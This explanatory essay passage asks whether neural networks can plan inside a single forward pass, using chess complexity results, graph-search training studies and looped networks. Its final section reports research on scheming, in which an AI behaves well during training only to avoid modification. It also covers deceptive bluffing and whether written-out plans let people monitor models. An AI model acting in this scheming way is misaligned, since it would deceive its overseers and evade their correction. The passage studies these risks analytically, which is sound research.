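Complexity theory supports a stronger claim, that no network of fixed depth can solve chess in its general form. The argument has three premises.

1. On a board of *n* by *n* squares, deciding whether White can force a win is *EXPTIME-complete*, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved this in 1981, in *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n*. They left out the drawing rules that keep games short.
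2. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in a class called *TC0*, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, if each gate can count its active inputs and compare the count with a threshold. "Limited precision" means that the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the input length.
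3. No EXPTIME-complete problem belongs to this class. Everything in it takes at most polynomial time, and some exponential-time problems provably take longer.

So on large enough boards, no such network judges every position correctly in one forward pass. This doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it doesn't show that a practical search would do better, because the 1981 result also rules out every program that runs in polynomial time, including a search engine with a realistic time limit. Separating the two requires a problem that ordinary programs solve quickly and shallow circuits can't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions whose results are partly random. Ordinary programs can solve it in polynomial time, but circuits of very low depth can't if some widely believed conjectures are true.

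The second premise also assumes a single procedure that works for every board size. Nobody has proved that a separate shallow network for each size, with different weights, would fail.

The usual reply to the argument is that chess has only one board size, so in principle a table could hold the correct result for every position. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their limits apply to large enough inputs and mostly to exact solutions. Strong play doesn't have to be exact. DeepMind's largest chess transformer misses about one puzzle in twenty and still beats almost everyone at blitz. Hardness proofs also concern worst-case positions, which may be very different from those that arise in games.

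A game can have a huge tree and still not need search. Fraenkel later made this point with nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Even a moderate game of nim has more possible moves than chess, yet the winning strategy is very easy. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move is losing exactly when every column has an even number of 1s. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, so the middle column has a single 1, and the player to move wins by reducing the 3 to 1. A shallow circuit can apply this rule without examining any continuation. Nobody has found anything like it for chess, and the 1981 result shows that no quick rule can be right for every position on every size of board.

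### Learning to search a graph

Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. Researchers study this by giving a model a graph, which is a set of points joined by links, and asking for the next point on a route to a goal.

The distance a transformer can search in a graph can grow exponentially with its number of layers. Suppose the network stores, for every point, a list of the points reachable from it. If A's list includes B, a layer can add everything on B's list to A's, so each layer can double the number of steps the lists cover. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with *k* layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps if *k* is at least 3, which gives 33 steps with eight layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that *d* layers are enough to decide whether one point can reach another in any graph of up to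 2^((*d*−20)/2) points, which gives 1,024 points with forty layers.

This shortcut works because there is no opponent. A route from A to B and a route from B to C always combine into a route from A to C, but a plan in chess has to work against every reply. Suppose two players take turns moving around a graph, with one trying to reach a goal and the other trying to prevent it. Deciding who wins is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so complexity theorists don't expect a similar doubling trick to work for such games.

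Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that small transformers learn to merge lists in this way only when trained on suitable examples. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually a step or two away. A six-layer network trained on such graphs was unreliable on longer routes, including lengths that had occurred in training. When the researchers balanced the route lengths in the training data and removed misleading shortcuts, the network became almost perfect. A version trained on problems needing up to 12 steps of look-ahead also managed 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

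Training succeeded less often as the graphs grew, until hardly any run worked. Larger networks didn't help. On graphs of 31 points, Saparov and colleagues found no relation between a network's size and the amount of training it needed to find the solution. Letting the network write out its search step by step reduced the number of layers it needed, but larger graphs were still difficult. These models were tiny by the standards of language models, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

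Increasing model size helps more when a shortcut can replace search. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained models on examples from a single graph and tested whether they could tell if one point can reach another. Larger models did better on grids but showed no comparable improvement on graphs of many separate chains. On a grid whose links all run up or to the right, a route exists exactly when the goal is neither below nor to the left of the start. A model that has learned the points' coordinates can compare them instead of tracing a route, much as a nim player can use the binary digits of the pile sizes instead of searching through possible moves.

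The training signal also matters. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star-shaped graphs with several equally long branches leading out from a centre. The model is given a goal at the end of one branch and has to name the first point on the way there. The researchers trained each model on a single branch length and gave it credit only for the final answer. An eight-layer transformer learned to handle branches of three steps, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, after extra training on the task, reached five.

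Models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems learned a procedure that worked for up to eight steps. Network depth therefore did not prevent the models from learning the longer problems. A model that gets halfway along an eight-step branch gets no credit for its progress, so training has little to reinforce. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out each step, the models solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates.

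Chess training looks more like the favourable cases. A large collection of positions includes both mates in one and mates in four, so a network can learn longer calculations by building on shorter ones. ChessBench also grades every legal move instead of recording only who won the game.

### More steps from the same layers

A network can also gain serial depth by running its layers repeatedly. A network with *L* layers that runs them *R* times has an effective depth of *L* × *R* (*Loop, Think, & Generalize*, 2026). In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), networks of this kind trained on easy problems, including mazes and chess puzzles, then solved harder ones when run for more iterations.

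Extra iterations can also reduce accuracy. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), the accuracy of older designs on chess puzzles fell sharply after about 70 iterations. The paper's own networks, which received the puzzle again at every step and were trained to make incremental progress, kept their accuracy as the iterations increased. These changes also improved accuracy by 4%. Sokoban agents benefit from extra iterations as well, and *Looped Actor* (2026) presents a policy that varies the number of iterations with the state of the game. But depth helps only if the network learns to use it during training, and DeepMind's small chess transformers gained nothing from going from 8 layers to 16.

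Serial depth has grown slowly in language models. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in ordinary text with a serial depth above 17,000. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Designs that pass internal states from one step to the next could increase depth quickly, though the measured depth depends on whether people can read the intermediate steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma, which refines its text over many rounds, has 28.6 times the depth of the matching Gemma model if its intermediate drafts are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable.

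### What chess supplied

Chess suited amortization for several reasons, most of which don't apply to open-ended strategy, such as a negotiation or a rivalry between companies.

| Condition | Chess | Open-ended strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Source of good answers | A search engine, or self-play guided by search | No engine; results come late and have many causes |
| Examples | 15.3 billion evaluated moves | Few comparable cases |
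| Rules | Fixed and fully known | The participants can change them or invent new options |
| Information | Complete | Others hide their plans and resources |
| Errors | Often small, and the next game starts afresh | Some are irreversible |

Of these, complete information seems the easiest to do without, because DeepNash and the Barrage network learned to play Stratego well without knowing the identities of the opponent's pieces. Self-play can also replace a teacher. But both programs needed an exact simulator to play huge numbers of games, and nobody has one for a negotiation. Language models could negotiate with each other instead, though they would then be learning to deal with language models rather than people, and both sides might have the same blind spots, as KataGo's did in self-play.

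Ordinary text is a partial substitute for ChessBench's training data, since it describes many strategic decisions and their outcomes. But text seldom shows what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, whereas ChessBench includes an estimate of how each legal move would turn out.

### From games to scheming

Some AI safety researchers worry that a trained network might plan against the people training it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents. They argue that training may favour such systems because a search procedure works in varied situations and can be more compact than a long list of rules. Pressure to compute quickly makes such systems less likely,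 and a fixed-length forward pass imposes a strict time limit.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a system that behaves well in training only to avoid modification. It would need an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights, some understanding that training is selecting it, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a similar pattern scheming. His personal estimate of its probability is roughly 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems capable of it. He thinks training might select against scheming because of the extra reasoning it requires, but he does not consider this decisive.

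The game results support only a small part of this reasoning. Leela's look-ahead shows that ordinary training can produce some planning inside a forward pass, in a narrow range of positions. DeepNash's bluffs show that a network can mislead an opponent without explicit search, so misleading behaviour alone doesn't prove that a system has worked out a plan. But DeepNash learned its bluffs over an enormous number of games, and a scheme against developers would probably have to succeed without such practice. Both accounts also require a network to have goals outside the game and some representation of its own training, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a chess or Stratego network has either.

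Tests of language models that can't write out their steps give some idea of how complicated an unwritten plan could be. With its reasoning switched off and a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 managed seven steps on the star graphs, by a lenient standard that required only a score reliably above chance for at least one number of branches. Xu and colleagues infer that models may have to write out complex plans, which would let people monitor those plans. They note, however, that star graphs are an unusual task and that they couldn't train GPT-5.4 on it.

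Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measured the same ability by how long problems take people, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025). Without writing out any reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the mathematics problems that would take a person three and a half minutes, and this time horizon had been doubling about every nine months. The times are rough because a language model estimated how long people would take. Some of the steps that a person must work through may also be ones a model can recall. Recall doesn't help with a star graph, and GPT-4o could only guess on one with 13 points, even after training on the task.
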